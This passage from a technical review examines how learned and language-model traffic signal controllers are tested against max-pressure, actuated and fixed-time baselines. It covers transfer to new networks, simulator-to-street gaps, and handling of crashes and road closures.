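Alsaqabi's baseline controller gives five waiting vehicles 19.5 seconds of green, whether the other street is empty or jammed. Unlike an ordinary actuated controller, it does not end a green when a gap in traffic appears. It also cannot skip phases, so even at night, a four-phase cycle with 15-second minimum greens and 3-second yellows takes at least 72 seconds. The learned controller cannot skip phases either, but it observes the queues and waiting times in every lane.

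Alsaqabi tuned the baseline by choosing the threshold of 50 vehicles, which gave the lowest delay over the test day. That is more tuning than many baselines get, but it adjusted only one number, while the learned controller had 500,000 training steps. The fixed-time plan received less attention. It used the same green times all day, whereas many cities would use separate plans for the peaks. The 34% is therefore the advantage over this particular formula, and it could be much smaller against a well-tuned actuated controller.

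The max-pressure formula ignores the time lost in changing phases, so although the method seems to need no tuning, the minimum green has a large effect on how much time it wastes. *LightSim* (2026), which presents a fast simulator that models traffic as a flow rather than as individual vehicles, sets this minimum at 5 seconds. At Main Street and Oak Street, a controller that changed phase after every 5 seconds of green would spend 51% of its time on yellow and all-red.

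In the *LightSim* tests, PPO and deep Q-learning both beat max-pressure and fixed-time control at a single intersection after 100,000 training steps, with five seeds each. Deep Q-learning's lead grew as traffic got heavier. *LightSim* also compared several rewards, and rewarding low pressure left queues a third shorter than rewarding short queues directly. Trying several rewards and keeping the best is a form of tuning, so a baseline should get a similar search over its settings.

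### Typed decision models

Typed decision models are language models that pick one option from a list and give a probability for each option, without writing text. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, as signal controllers. Unlike Traffic-R1, neither was trained for the task.

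The tests simulated half an hour of traffic on four networks in SUMO, with three random seeds, and the controllers made a decision every 5 seconds. Each cell below gives the average waiting time in seconds, then the throughput in vehicles per hour.

| Network | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | Longest queue | PPO | Jev | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intersection | 19.40 / 404 | 6.00 / 399 | 6.03 / 401 | 4.16 / 401 | 3.65 / 375 | 4.37 / 413 |
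| Cologne intersection | 8.98 / 438 | 0.48 / 379 | 0.52 / 347 | 0.48 / 393 | 1.21 / 370 | 0.45 / 398 |
| Grid of four | 8.34 / 280 | 0.88 / 229 | 0.36 / 248 | 0.41 / 268 | 0.32 / 244 | 0.73 / 228 |
| Three in Cologne | 6.24 / 663 | 0.98 / 711 | 53.55 / 596 | 1.64 / 764 | 4.76 / 720 | 62.83 / 590 |

At least one typed model beat max-pressure control and PPO on waiting time in each of the first three networks. On the three Cologne intersections, both typed models did worse than max-pressure control and PPO, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions did far worse than a fixed timetable.

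The "longest queue" baseline simply gives green to the phase with the most waiting vehicles. It uses the same summary of the traffic as the typed models, which helps to separate the model's contribution from that of its input. Jev clearly beat this rule at the artificial intersection but lost to it at the single Cologne intersection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the summary, which adds up the traffic for each phase, with a lane-by-lane list, Jev's waiting time at the artificial intersection rose from 3.65 to 297 seconds.

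Three runs per network are too few when a controller occasionally fails badly. On the three Cologne intersections, the longest-queue rule had a mean of 53.55 seconds and a standard deviation of 91.51. Two runs at about 0.7 seconds and one at about 159 would produce those numbers. With only one seed, the rule could easily have come out as the best controller on that network.

The PPO baseline had little training. It ran for 100,000 steps on each single intersection but only 30,000, or about 83 episodes, on the three-intersection Cologne network, which was the most difficult. Independent PPO in RESCO needed about 1,400 episodes on a grid, so the study is weak evidence that typed models can match reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed-time plan only as "predetermined", so its long waits may reflect poor timings.

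The two scores also rank the controllers differently. On the Cologne intersection and the grid of four, fixed-time control had the longest waiting times but also the highest throughput, even though shorter waits should let more vehicles finish. This may be because the waiting-time score averages over the vehicles in the network at each moment, so it would not count vehicles held outside.

Zhang and colleagues list demand of about 202, 219, 140 and 332 vehicles for the four networks. These figures match the numbers of vehicles that completed their trips under fixed-time control in half an hour. On the last network, PPO served about 382 vehicles in the same time, so the true demand must have been higher than 332. Without the true demand, nobody can work out how many vehicles each controller left unserved.

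Phase changes in these tests also lost unrealistically little time, with a yellow of only 2 seconds. At Main Street and Oak Street, each change loses 5.2 seconds, so controllers that switch often would lose more time there.

The typed models were cheap to run. Jev made 9,720 decisions for about $0.67, typically responding in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. All four chat models in the comparison were slower and more expensive.

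### What a fair test needs

When a learned controller would replace an actuated one, the baseline should be the actuated controller with its real rules, after an engineer has retuned its minimum greens, maximum greens and gap times. If the supplier trains the learned controller for months while the actuated one keeps timings from ten years ago, part of the measured improvement will come from the outdated timings.

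The test should also include max-pressure control with a well-chosen minimum green, because it may achieve most of the improvement without training. If the learned controller comes with new cameras, the test also needs a simple rule that uses the same camera data. Otherwise the city cannot tell whether an improvement comes from the model or the cameras. All the controllers must obey the same limits, including pedestrian crossing times and the full 5.2-second clearance interval.

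The supplier and the engineer should tune their controllers on one set of days and test them on another. The supplier should also choose the final version before the test begins, because the best of many test results is partly due to luck.

Riehl and colleagues recommend a warm-up period so that measurement does not start on empty roads. Each vehicle's travel time should run from its scheduled departure, even if the vehicle has to wait outside the network, and the simulation should continue until every vehicle has finished. If a controller leaves traffic permanently stuck, the report should include the number of unfinished trips alongside the average travel time.

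They also recommend at least 10 to 20 runs per controller, with the same seeds for each, so that all face the same random variations in traffic. In their example of ramp meters, the signals at motorway entrances, two settings differed by 4% on average over 20 runs each. The scores varied so much between runs that a gap at least that large would occur by chance 46% of the time if the settings were equally good. The learned controller's lead over SCOOT in Suzhou was about as small.

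The results should include the worst run and the delay for each movement as well as the averages, and should give every reduction as a percentage of the baseline's score. If the controllers' ranking changes in a second simulator, the city should check both simulators against queues and travel times measured at the intersection before trusting either result.

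## Use on new road networks without retraining

Researchers usually test a learned controller on the same roads and traffic they used to train it. A city that buys a finished model, or keeps one for several years, will run it in conditions the training did not include. Traffic at the same intersection can change, for instance when a new school doubles the left turns from one street. The city can also move the model to an intersection with another layout, such as a T-junction. Any model trained in simulation has to work with real detectors, weather and drivers once it is installed. A controller may handle one of these changes well and another badly.

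### New traffic at the same intersection

Kwesiga and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, trained two versions of their eight-phase controller, Model I on traffic pattern A alone and Model II on patterns A, B and C. Each pattern is a table of how many vehicles per hour travel from each approach to each exit.

Their baseline was demanding. They used Synchro to optimise an actuated controller separately for every test pattern, so the baseline was tuned to traffic that the models had never met. It had detectors for every movement and the same minimum greens and clearance intervals as the models. On the familiar pattern A, averaged over ten two-hour runs, both models cut delay for every movement:

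| Movement | Model I, reduction in delay | Model II, reduction in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound left | 27.3% | 25.8% |
| Eastbound through | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Westbound left | 23.1% | 18.5% |
| Westbound through | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Northbound left | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Northbound through | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| Southbound left | 29.7% | 23.4% |
| Southbound through | 28.3% | 30.0% |

The main street's through traffic gained least, so on this pattern the models did not shorten the average wait at the side street's expense.

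Kwesiga and colleagues measured how much two patterns differ using the structural similarity index, which comes from image processing. The index compares the average and spread of the numbers in two tables, and whether high and low entries fall in the same places. Subtracting it from 1 gives a dissimilarity, which is zero for identical patterns.

| Test pattern | Dissimilarity to A, Model I's only pattern | Dissimilarity to Model II's nearest pattern | Result |
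|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both models beat actuated control on most movements, but not westbound through |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Model II did much better than Model I on the busier movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Model I was worse than actuated control on eastbound left and through; Model II was better on most movements |

In pattern D, much more of the traffic uses the eastbound approach, but Model I kept using a phase order that suited pattern A. Model II, which was trained on three patterns, largely avoided this problem and did only slightly worse on pattern A, although it needed about 1,250 training episodes to converge instead of 500.

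Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that Model II outperforms actuated control even when demand is highly dissimilar to its training demand. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion, because Model II had trained on pattern B, which is only 0.349 from D. They never tested it on demand as far from its training patterns as D was from Model I's. Model II also produced slightly longer delays than actuated control for the northbound and southbound left turns, which carried just 60 vehicles an hour. The reward counts total delay, so movements with few vehicles have little effect on it.

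Demand in all the patterns stayed between 50% and 105% of the intersection's capacity. Below that range, minimum greens determine most of the timing, and well above it both kinds of controller follow a nearly fixed schedule. Leaving out those conditions makes differences easier to find, but a city also has to run its signals at night and in gridlock. The simulated intersection also had no right turns or detector faults, and its drivers used SUMO's default settings.

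The total volume of traffic can change as well as its pattern. In *SelectLight* (2026), a predictive program works out several signal plans for the current traffic, and a learned policy picks one. When demand doubled, the policy did 9.7% worse than a version trained at the higher demand. Two other learned controllers did 26% and 67% worse than their own retrained versions.

### Traffic-R1 in Jinan and Hangzhou

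Zou and colleagues trained Traffic-R1 on expert labels and an artificial grid, then tested it on the Jinan and Hangzhou datasets without retraining. They trained the competing learned controllers on the same grid. In a separate comparison, they retrained those controllers on each test dataset. The table gives average travel time in seconds.

| Dataset | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | CoLight, not retrained | Advanced-CoLight, retrained | Traffic-R1, not retrained | Traffic-R1's lead over max-pressure |
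|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 453 | 274 | 472 | 247 | 270 | 1.5% |
| Jinan 2 | 370 | 246 | 450 | 236 | 240 | 2.8% |
| Jinan 3 | 385 | 246 | 499 | 243 | 238 | 3.1% |
| Hangzhou 1 | 498 | 290 | 495 | 285 | 278 | 4.0% |
| Hangzhou 2 | 409 | 350 | 435 | 323 | 324 | 7.3% |

On Jinan 1, Traffic-R1 cut travel time by 40% compared with the timetable, but max-pressure control achieved nearly all of that reduction with no training. The tables don't report how much results varied between runs, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. The advantage in average waiting time was larger, from 5% on Jinan 3 to 51% on the second Hangzhou dataset.

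Llama 3.3, a general language model with 70 billion parameters and no traffic training, produced travel times only 0.7% to 2.3% longer than Traffic-R1's. Much of the ability to transfer therefore seems to come from the input, which gives the total queue for each phase and so makes the choice of phase easy. The special training let Traffic-R1 do slightly better with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

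In Zou and colleagues' results, retrained Advanced-CoLight had lower travel times than Traffic-R1 on three of the five datasets, by 23 seconds on Jinan 1, about 4 on Jinan 2 and about 1 on Hangzhou 2. Retrained Efficient-CoLight also had a lower travel time on Jinan 1. These results contradict the paper's claim that Traffic-R1 outperforms all baselines, including those trained on the test datasets.

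The competing controllers' scores with and without retraining differ by improbably round amounts. On Jinan 1, CoLight's travel time is 472.44 seconds without retraining and 272.44 with it, a difference of exactly 200. On the other four datasets, its differences are exactly 200, 250, 200 and 100 seconds. Across MPLight, AttendLight and the three versions of CoLight, 24 of the 25 pairs differ by a whole number of seconds, although the tables give hundredths. If the scores came from separate simulations, only about one pair in a hundred would do so. Zou and colleagues do not explain the pattern, which does not appear in the scores for Traffic-R1 or max-pressure control. It makes the tables unreliable evidence of how badly the other controllers transfer.

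The test networks also closely resemble the training network. All are rectangular grids of 12 or 16 intersections with the same four phases, in the same simulator. The test datasets contain 2,983 to 6,984 vehicles an hour, and training used up to 8,000. The model's input does not describe the shape of the network. The tests vary demand more than layout, and they leave out T-junctions, five-way intersections and streets with unusual turn restrictions. For their street trial, Zou and colleagues had to merge lanes that served the same movement and add a compulsory pedestrian phase at peak hours, neither of which appeared in the simulated tests.

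### CROSS and the strength of a simple rule

In *CROSS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in SUMO and got a different result for max-pressure control. Their controller sorts traffic into six learned patterns and sends each decision to two of six small "expert" neural networks. They trained it on three artificial road networks together, then tested it on Jinan and Hangzhou without retraining. GESA and Unicorn, earlier controllers designed to work on many road networks, were trained the same way. The table gives average trip times in seconds.

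| Network | Fixed-time | Max-pressure | GESA | Unicorn | CROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial five-by-five grid, used in training | 711 | 817 | 1,130 | 391 | 344 |
| Jinan 1 | 462 | 288 | 342 | 593 | 314 |
| Jinan 2 | 378 | 285 | 312 | 504 | 310 |
| Jinan 3 | 419 | 277 | 321 | 528 | 303 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 575 | 332 | 374 | 458 | 356 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 507 | 325 | 353 | 505 | 356 |

CROSS took less than half as long as max-pressure control on the training grid but was 7% to 10% slower than it on all five unfamiliar datasets. Unicorn beat the timetable by 45% on the training grid but did worse than it on every Jinan dataset. A city could not have predicted these results from the controllers' good training scores.

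These averages include only completed trips, but CROSS and max-pressure control completed trips at almost the same rate in Jinan and Hangzhou, so the excluded trips do not explain the ranking. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the max-pressure rule itself, which involves no training on one network that could make it perform worse on another.

Demand may also be part of the reason. Arrivals on the five-by-five training grid ranged from 32 to 752 vehicles a minute, compared with 50 to 136 on Jinan 1. Max-pressure control did badly in the surges and well in the steadier traffic, so the ranking might be different in a city with sharp peaks. Even so, a supplier who claims that a model works in any city should have to show that it beats max-pressure control there.

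### Shared representations and varied training

A small neural network normally has a fixed list of inputs and outputs, which ties it to one intersection layout. Its second output might mean a green light for through traffic on Main Street at one intersection and for left turns from the north at another. Adding unused inputs and outputs lets the network run at both intersections, but the second output still means something different at each.

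Braun (2026), in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*, avoids this by having the network score movements. Ordinary code then adds up the scores for each phase on the local list. Suppose the network gives Main Street's two through movements scores of 1.2 and 0.7, and Oak Street's 0.6 and −0.4:

Main Street: 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9

Oak Street: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

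The network scores each traffic movement. The code then adds up the scores in each phase and gives the green to the phase with the highest total. The same network can run at a T-junction without retraining, because it scores fewer movements and the code groups them into different phases. The network does not control minimum green or yellow times. One weakness is that a phase with more movements can get the green just because it has more scores to add.

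Braun trained one policy on four German cities and tested it on a fifth, Stuttgart, where it had higher throughput than every baseline. In Mannheim, which was in the training set, it did worse than a rule that serves the longest queues. The learned policy could change its choice every 5 seconds and the conventional controllers only every 10, which may explain some of its success. It also worked better when it picked phases at random according to their probabilities than when it always picked the highest-scoring phase. Random selection makes safety testing harder because the same traffic can lead to different signals.

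Domain randomisation varies the roads and traffic during training so that the policy cannot succeed by memorising one network. A real city may then look like one more variation. *TransferLight* (Schmidt, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) trained a controller on randomly generated networks with different road lengths, numbers of intersections and departure peaks. At a single intersection in Cologne, the controller performed about as well as max-pressure control. On a network of eight Cologne intersections, it beat every baseline, including a CoLight controller trained on that network. But CoLight was a weak baseline because it had failed to control some of the intersections there.

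Randomisation helps only with the conditions the designer chose to vary. On grids larger than any it had trained on, Braun's policy had a trip completion rate 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points higher than max-pressure control. It fell behind max-pressure control when he removed the signals from half or three-quarters of the intersections. In *LATS* (2026), every learned controller that was moved from a uniform artificial grid to the irregular streets of Monaco performed worse.

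Some designs transfer well because the neural network controls only a small part of the signal decision. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the neural network sets one coefficient in a max-pressure formula, and the formula determines the phase. A policy trained on streets in Qinzhou, China, had 2.4% more delay in Lianyungang than one trained there. *SelectLight*, whose plans come from a predictive program, performed 8.1% and 2.7% worse when its policies moved between two Chinese road networks, while the next-best method performed 16% and 29% worse. These percentages compare each method with its own retrained version, so even a mediocre controller can have a small transfer loss. A city also needs to know how the model compares with its present signals.

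### From the simulator to the street

Al Rafi and colleagues studied the last change, from simulation to real streets, using only simulators. They trained controllers in CityFlow and ran them in SUMO, which they altered in controlled ways to represent the real world. Without those alterations, travel times in the two simulators differed by at most 19 seconds, so larger losses come mainly from the alterations.

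They divide the mismatch into four parts. In an observation gap, detector readings differ from the true traffic. In an action gap, the signals do not carry out the controller's commands, or carry them out late. In a transition gap, vehicles move differently than in training. In a reward gap, the city wants something the training score left out.

The table shows average travel times in seconds for some of the changes. The "best remedy" column gives the most successful correction method tried on the learned controller.

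| Change | Deep Q-learning | Deep Q-learning, best remedy | Fixed-time | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, detectors cover only 20 metres | 665 | 153 | 198 | 149 |
| Tempe, snow | 1,179 | 214 | 221 | 307 |
| Bullhead City, rain | 2,147 | 131 | 208 | 288 |
| Three intersections in Cologne, each detector has a 5% chance of failure | 144 | 73 | 169 | 1,257 |
| Ingolstadt, each detector has a 50% chance of failure | 38 | 116 | 54 | 42 |

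A 20-metre zone holds about four waiting cars per lane, so the learned controller cannot distinguish a queue of four from a queue of thirty. In the simulated snow, vehicles accelerate at a fifth of the normal rate, so a green that used to clear a queue no longer does. The effects differ widely between sites. Rain raised the learned controller's travel time in Tempe only from 151 to 167 seconds, but almost stopped traffic in Bullhead City.

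Max-pressure control is also unsafe under some faults. Al Rafi and colleagues assume that a dead detector reports an empty road. A road that appears empty has no pressure, so the rule may never give it a green, which would explain the result in Cologne. American detectors are safer in this respect because they normally fail by registering a vehicle all the time. A city could apply the same principle to a learned controller by treating a suspect detector as a constant request for green.

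Delayed actions caused the largest typical losses. Some signals show drivers a countdown before changing, so a phase that the controller requests now may start 20 to 60 seconds later, when the queues have changed. Training under the same delay helped only a little. Methods that predict the traffic at the moment the phase will begin, and choose a phase to suit it, recovered most of the loss, even when they were set to a 20-second delay and the real delay was longer.

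Stricter rules on phase order did much less harm, although some ruled out about 43% of the phase changes the simulator had allowed. A mask that limited the controller to permitted changes reduced the loss further.

For the other gaps, no remedy worked everywhere. Estimating the true vehicle count behind a noisy reading generally did better than training the controller to ignore the noise. Grounded action transformation compares what happens in the simulator and on the street after the same action, then alters the simulated actions until the results match. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to several intersections. But in Ingolstadt, where half-failed detectors barely affected the original controller, every remedy made it worse, and even the best tripled travel time.

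A city could not count on the figures in the "best remedy" column, because Al Rafi and colleagues chose the winning method for each case after seeing the results, averaged its five best versions and used one random seed. Several of the methods also need up to 100 one-hour runs in the target environment. On a real street with three busy hours each weekday, 100 runs would put traffic under an unfinished controller for almost seven weeks. Domain randomisation needs no such runs, but in Ingolstadt it raised travel time from 36 to 154 seconds in a test where the detectors covered 100 metres and worked normally.

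### Tests before switching on an imported model

The supplier should state which networks and traffic patterns the model trained on. The city can then compare them with its own counts for school days, holidays, nights and major events, using the same dissimilarity measure as Kwesiga and colleagues. No study has established a safe limit for this measure, but the city can use it to find the hours that most need testing. If the Friday evening peak is unlike anything in the training data, the city can keep its existing timings on Friday evenings until the supplier has retrained the model.

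The next step is a simulation of the actual intersection, with the city's own phase list and timing limits. Braun's software builds its phases automatically from the SUMO network, and he warns that nobody has verified them as real signal plans. The baselines should be the city's retuned controller and max-pressure control. Results for each movement matter because Model I's trouble with pattern D was mostly on one approach.

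Connecting the model at each new site can introduce errors. A technician can check the wiring and software together by simulating one vehicle on each approach in turn, with the other approaches empty. If a vehicle on Oak Street makes the model select a green for Main Street, the inputs are swapped.

The city should then simulate faults and bad weather. It can switch off each detector, reduce the camera's view as fog or a parked truck would, delay the commands, and slow the vehicles as rain and snow do. It should also combine these conditions, since a storm can both blind a camera and slow traffic. Each test should have a limit at which the fallback plan takes over, such as a queue that reaches the previous intersection or a red light that exceeds the permitted maximum. Engineers also need to confirm that the switch happens.

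Before the model controls anything, it can run beside the existing controller for several weeks, reading live detectors and recording the phases it would have chosen. This reveals missing data, choices that the mask repeatedly blocks and movements that the model would rarely serve. It cannot show whether traffic would have improved, because the queues still result from the old controller's decisions. The first live hours should therefore be at a time of moderate traffic, with an engineer watching and ready to restore the old timings. Engineers should repeat the affected tests whenever lanes are added, cameras are moved or the model is retrained.

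## Collisions, road closures and emergency vehicles

On a normal day, a long queue means many vehicles will leave when the light turns green. A controller trained only on normal days relies on this pattern, which may not hold after a crash because the vehicles at the front cannot move.

### What an incident changes

An incident can reduce capacity, the number of vehicles that can get through in a given time. A lane with a green light lets through about one vehicle every two seconds, so a 30-second green serves about 30 vehicles from Main Street's two through lanes, but only 15 if a crash closes one lane. If 20 vehicles arrive in each 90-second cycle with one lane closed, the queue grows by five vehicles per cycle, or 100 in half an hour.

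The share of drivers who turn also changes, because those who hear about the crash turn off early. If left turns into Oak Street rise from three per cycle to eight, a 10-second left-turn green serves only five of them. The queue may also grow past the detectors, and the controller then can't measure its real length.

*ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a learned policy can mishandle a blocked road. The policy receives the growing queue and waiting time but no information about the obstruction, so it may keep giving that approach a green, as it would if the vehicles could leave. Suppose a crash blocks every eastbound lane of Main Street just before the stop line, with 14 vehicles behind it, no westbound traffic coming, and 6 vehicles waiting on Oak Street. The policy gives Main Street the green, no vehicles move, and Main Street's queue is longer at the next decision.

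Max-pressure control makes the same mistake, since the road beyond the crash is empty:

Main Street: 14 − 0 = 14

Oak Street: 6 − 0 = 6

If the crash is on the far side of the intersection, the vehicles stuck behind it count as a downstream queue. Twelve such vehicles reduce Main Street's pressure to 14 − 12 = 2, and Oak Street gets the green. The rule can therefore respond well or badly to a crash depending on which side of the intersection it happens. A fixed timetable wastes Main Street's share of each cycle, but Oak Street still gets its turn.

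### Planning with predicted queues

*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* tests GNN-MPC, a model predictive controller that tries to avoid such mistakes by predicting the effect of a green before showing it. Every 10 seconds, it uses new measurements to try out sequences of phases in a model of the traffic, picks the sequence with the best predicted result and shows its first phase.

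The cost adds up the predicted queues and waiting times over the next 20 to 60 seconds:

cost = Σ (q + u) / k₁ + Σ w / k₂

Here q is the queue in the lanes at the stop line, u is the number of vehicles stopped further back, and w is the accumulated waiting time. The constants k₁ and k₂ put vehicles and seconds on a common scale. On the simpler of the two test networks, the cost includes only q.

GNN-MPC cannot check every possible plan, because eight phases at each of 16 intersections, planned two decisions ahead, give about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. It therefore searches for a better phase sequence at one intersection at a time, while the others keep their current plans. It adopts the new sequence only if doing so lowers the predicted cost for the whole network.

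The predictions come from graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between intersections and between lanes. The researchers trained them on simulated hours with random incidents, mostly under max-pressure control. The model is least accurate on the lanes affected by an incident. On those lanes in one road network, its predictions of the queue 10 seconds ahead were off by 0.68 vehicles on average, while assuming that the queue would not change gave an error of 0.08. GNN-MPC's success therefore probably does not come from accurate forecasts for the blocked lanes.

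### Five sets of incidents on a grid

The first test network is RESCO's artificial grid of 16 intersections. The researchers modeled each incident as a stopped vehicle in every blocked lane, and informed drivers look for another route. Incident durations follow real incident data and average 34.5 minutes. The researchers drew five scenarios with two incidents each and ran each scenario five times per controller. Every controller faced the same incidents, demand and random seeds, so any two controllers can be compared on 25 matched pairs of runs.

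The five learned baselines were independent deep Q-learning, independent PPO, MPLight, FMA2C and CoSLight, in which each controller also learns which other intersections to take information from. These are average travel times in seconds:

| Controller | One lane, 19 and 5 min | One lane, 7 and 29 min | Two lanes and a full closure, both to the end of the hour | Up to two lanes, last 14 min | Full closures, 10 and 5 min |
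|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 292 | 292 | 349 | 292 | 295 |
| Max-pressure | 162 | 163 | 282 | 163 | 170 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 152 | 220 | 573 | 149 | 156 |
| Independent PPO | 160 | 168 | 341 | 159 | 168 |
| MPLight | 161 | 162 | 233 | 161 | 166 |
| FMA2C | 214 | 215 | 277 | 215 | 220 |
| CoSLight | 190 | 191 | 265 | 190 | 195 |
| GNN-MPC | 139 | 140 | 208 | 139 | 143 |

Independent deep Q-learning beat max-pressure control in three of the four milder scenarios, including the one with two short full closures. In the long closure, its travel time was 64% longer than under a timetable that ignores traffic. Testing it only on closures of 5 and 10 minutes would not have revealed this problem.

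The 573-second figure probably understates how badly deep Q-learning performed, because SUMO clears jams by moving most stuck vehicles onward after five minutes. In the long closure, it moved 117 vehicles per run under deep Q-learning, 42 under max-pressure control, 2 under GNN-MPC and none under the timetable. But the study trained only one network per method and training condition, so another training run of deep Q-learning might have produced a network that coped better or failed somewhere else.

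GNN-MPC was faster than every baseline in all 25 pairs, but those pairs contain only five different sets of incidents, so the evidence is weaker than 25 independent pairs would provide. Much of the lead also has nothing to do with incidents. GNN-MPC was 34 seconds faster than max-pressure control on average, and 22 seconds of that remained when the researchers ran the same traffic without any incident. The long closure added the least time under the timetable, 59 seconds, although the timetable was slow on every day. The closure added 64 seconds under FMA2C, 69 under GNN-MPC, 121 under max-pressure control and 426 under deep Q-learning.

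### Training on incidents

The obvious remedy for a policy that has never met a crash is to include crashes in its training. The researchers trained each learned baseline both ways and reported whichever version did better in the evaluation, a choice that favours the baselines. Average travel times, in seconds, were:

| Controller | Grid, trained without incidents | Grid, trained with incidents | Ingolstadt, trained without | Ingolstadt, trained with |
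|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent deep Q-learning | 204 | 397 | 451 | 315 |
| Independent PPO | 182 | 709 | 321 | 319 |
| MPLight | 173 | 169 | 336 | 366 |
| FMA2C | 222 | 231 | 348 | 318 |
| CoSLight | 198 | 235 | 615 | 474 |

On the grid, training with incidents made four of the five controllers worse, and independent PPO became nearly four times as slow. On the second network, a simulation of Ingolstadt with 21 signals, the same training helped three controllers considerably but made MPLight worse. So a supplier's statement that its model "trained on incidents" is not evidence that the model handles them.

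### Queues hidden from the detectors

Approaches in Ingolstadt often widen into several lanes shortly before the stop line. The median length of these lanes is 24 metres, enough for about three cars. Lane detectors can measure the queue only back to the start of the lane, because a car further back has not yet chosen a lane. Under max-pressure control, about 60% of the total queue length was behind that point.

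Suppose 30 cars are waiting on Oak Street and 8 on Main Street. All 8 on Main Street are within range of the detectors, but only 3 on Oak Street are. Max-pressure control compares 3 with 8 and gives Main Street the green. Another 20 cars can join the Oak Street queue without changing the comparison.

In the simulation, some of these queues reached the edge of the map, so no more vehicles could enter. Of 4,240 scheduled vehicles, max-pressure control left an average of 193 outside for the whole run, compared with 12 under GNN-MPC. The study counts travel time from each vehicle's scheduled departure, which avoids the common mistake of excluding vehicles that never entered. Among vehicles that entered, travel times under the two controllers were almost equal, at 227 and 229 seconds.

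GNN-MPC had extra detectors on this network, covering most approaches up to 300 metres from the stop line. To separate the effect of the detectors from that of the predictions, the researchers also gave the upstream counts to max-pressure control and took them away from GNN-MPC:

| Controller | Trips completed | Vehicles never admitted | Average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 3,808 | 27 | 333 |
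| Max-pressure | 3,753 | 193 | 310 |
| Max-pressure with upstream counts | 3,840 | 15 | 268 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 3,802 | 20 | 308 |
| Independent PPO | 3,799 | 25 | 323 |
| MPLight | 3,701 | 162 | 340 |
| FMA2C | 3,856 | 29 | 313 |
| CoSLight | 3,432 | 44 | 477 |
| GNN-MPC without upstream counts | 3,794 | 174 | 306 |
| GNN-MPC | 3,958 | 12 | 233 |

GNN-MPC was about as slow as ordinary max-pressure control when it lacked the upstream counts. Adding those counts to the simple rule saved 41 of the 77 seconds between max-pressure control and GNN-MPC. A city with short turning lanes could therefore get about half of the improvement by placing detectors further back, without a learned model.

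The other 35 seconds are better evidence that the predictions help. Max-pressure control with upstream counts let nearly all vehicles into the network but left 116 more stuck there at the end than GNN-MPC did. Replacing the learned model with a conventional traffic model, while keeping the rest of the planner, raised travel time by 31% over nine runs. On the grid, where no lanes were short, the same replacement added only 3 seconds.

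GNN-MPC's 77-second lead over ordinary max-pressure control depends heavily on local geometry, since a single entry road accounts for all of it. Elsewhere, gains and losses roughly cancel out, and vehicles did clearly worse under GNN-MPC at 17 of the 67 approaches. Its lead over max-pressure control with upstream counts is smaller but comes from many more approaches. No incident-free runs were done in Ingolstadt, so it is unknown how much of either lead comes from handling incidents rather than a busy hour.

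### Knowing about the incident at once

The study assumes that GNN-MPC receives the location of an incident and the number of blocked lanes as soon as the incident starts, and receives notice as soon as it clears. Only the duration is unknown in advance. On a real street, somebody has to phone in the crash or notice it on a camera, and the first report may give the wrong lane.

This assumption matters little for GNN-MPC. Withholding the incident information raised travel time on the grid by 2 seconds and made no clear difference in Ingolstadt, though an effect of up to 8 seconds either way could have gone undetected in the nine runs there. The controller seems to get most of the information it needs from the growing queues. The study does not test false or outdated reports, which might do more harm than missing ones.

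Two other conditions would be harder to reproduce on a street. The controllers could change phase every 10 seconds, with 3 seconds of yellow and no minimum green. At Main Street and Oak Street, the 5.2-second clearance interval would leave 4.8 seconds of green, but a pedestrian needs 27 seconds. The simulation also assumes that planning takes no time. On a consumer graphics card, planning in its faster mode took 6.5 seconds on average in Ingolstadt and about 10 seconds on the grid, which is the whole interval between decisions. A version that planned less far ahead took 1.6 seconds in Ingolstadt and performed about as well.

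### Traffic-R1 and 200 written incidents

Traffic-R1 depends much more on reports, because its only information about a crash is a sentence in its input. Zou and colleagues condensed records from traffic management departments into 200 short incident descriptions. They treated the phase the traffic managers chose as the correct answer for each one. Traffic-R1 had not been trained on any incident text.

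| Model | Parameters | Share of answers matching the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.25 |
| LLMLight | 7 billion | 0.42 |
| Traffic-R1 | 3 billion | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.93 |

Traffic-R1's accuracy of 0.85 on 200 questions means about 30 wrong answers, compared with 24 for Qwen2.5 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the gap with Qwen2.5, but probably not the gap with DeepSeek-R1. The result is good for such a small model, but it does not support the paper's claim that Traffic-R1 beats larger general models by over 30% across the measures, since both of these models scored higher.

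Zou and colleagues print ten of the incidents with their accepted answers, including these five:

| Incident | Accepted phase |
|---|---|
| Crash in the eastbound lane, heavy congestion | East–west through |
| Vehicles spun out in the westbound lane | North–south through |
| School bus loading in the eastbound lane | North–south through |
| Marathon passing along the eastbound lane | East–west through |
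| Pedestrian struck in the northbound crosswalk | East–west through, or north–south left turns |

The first two are hard to reconcile. After the eastbound crash, the correct answer is a green for the direction with the crash, but after the westbound crash it is a green for the cross street. Both may have been sensible at the time. Perhaps one lane was still open in the first case and the manager wanted to clear the queue, but the description doesn't include those details. A model can only guess which kind of crash it is, and a wrong guess is scored the same as sending traffic towards an injured person.

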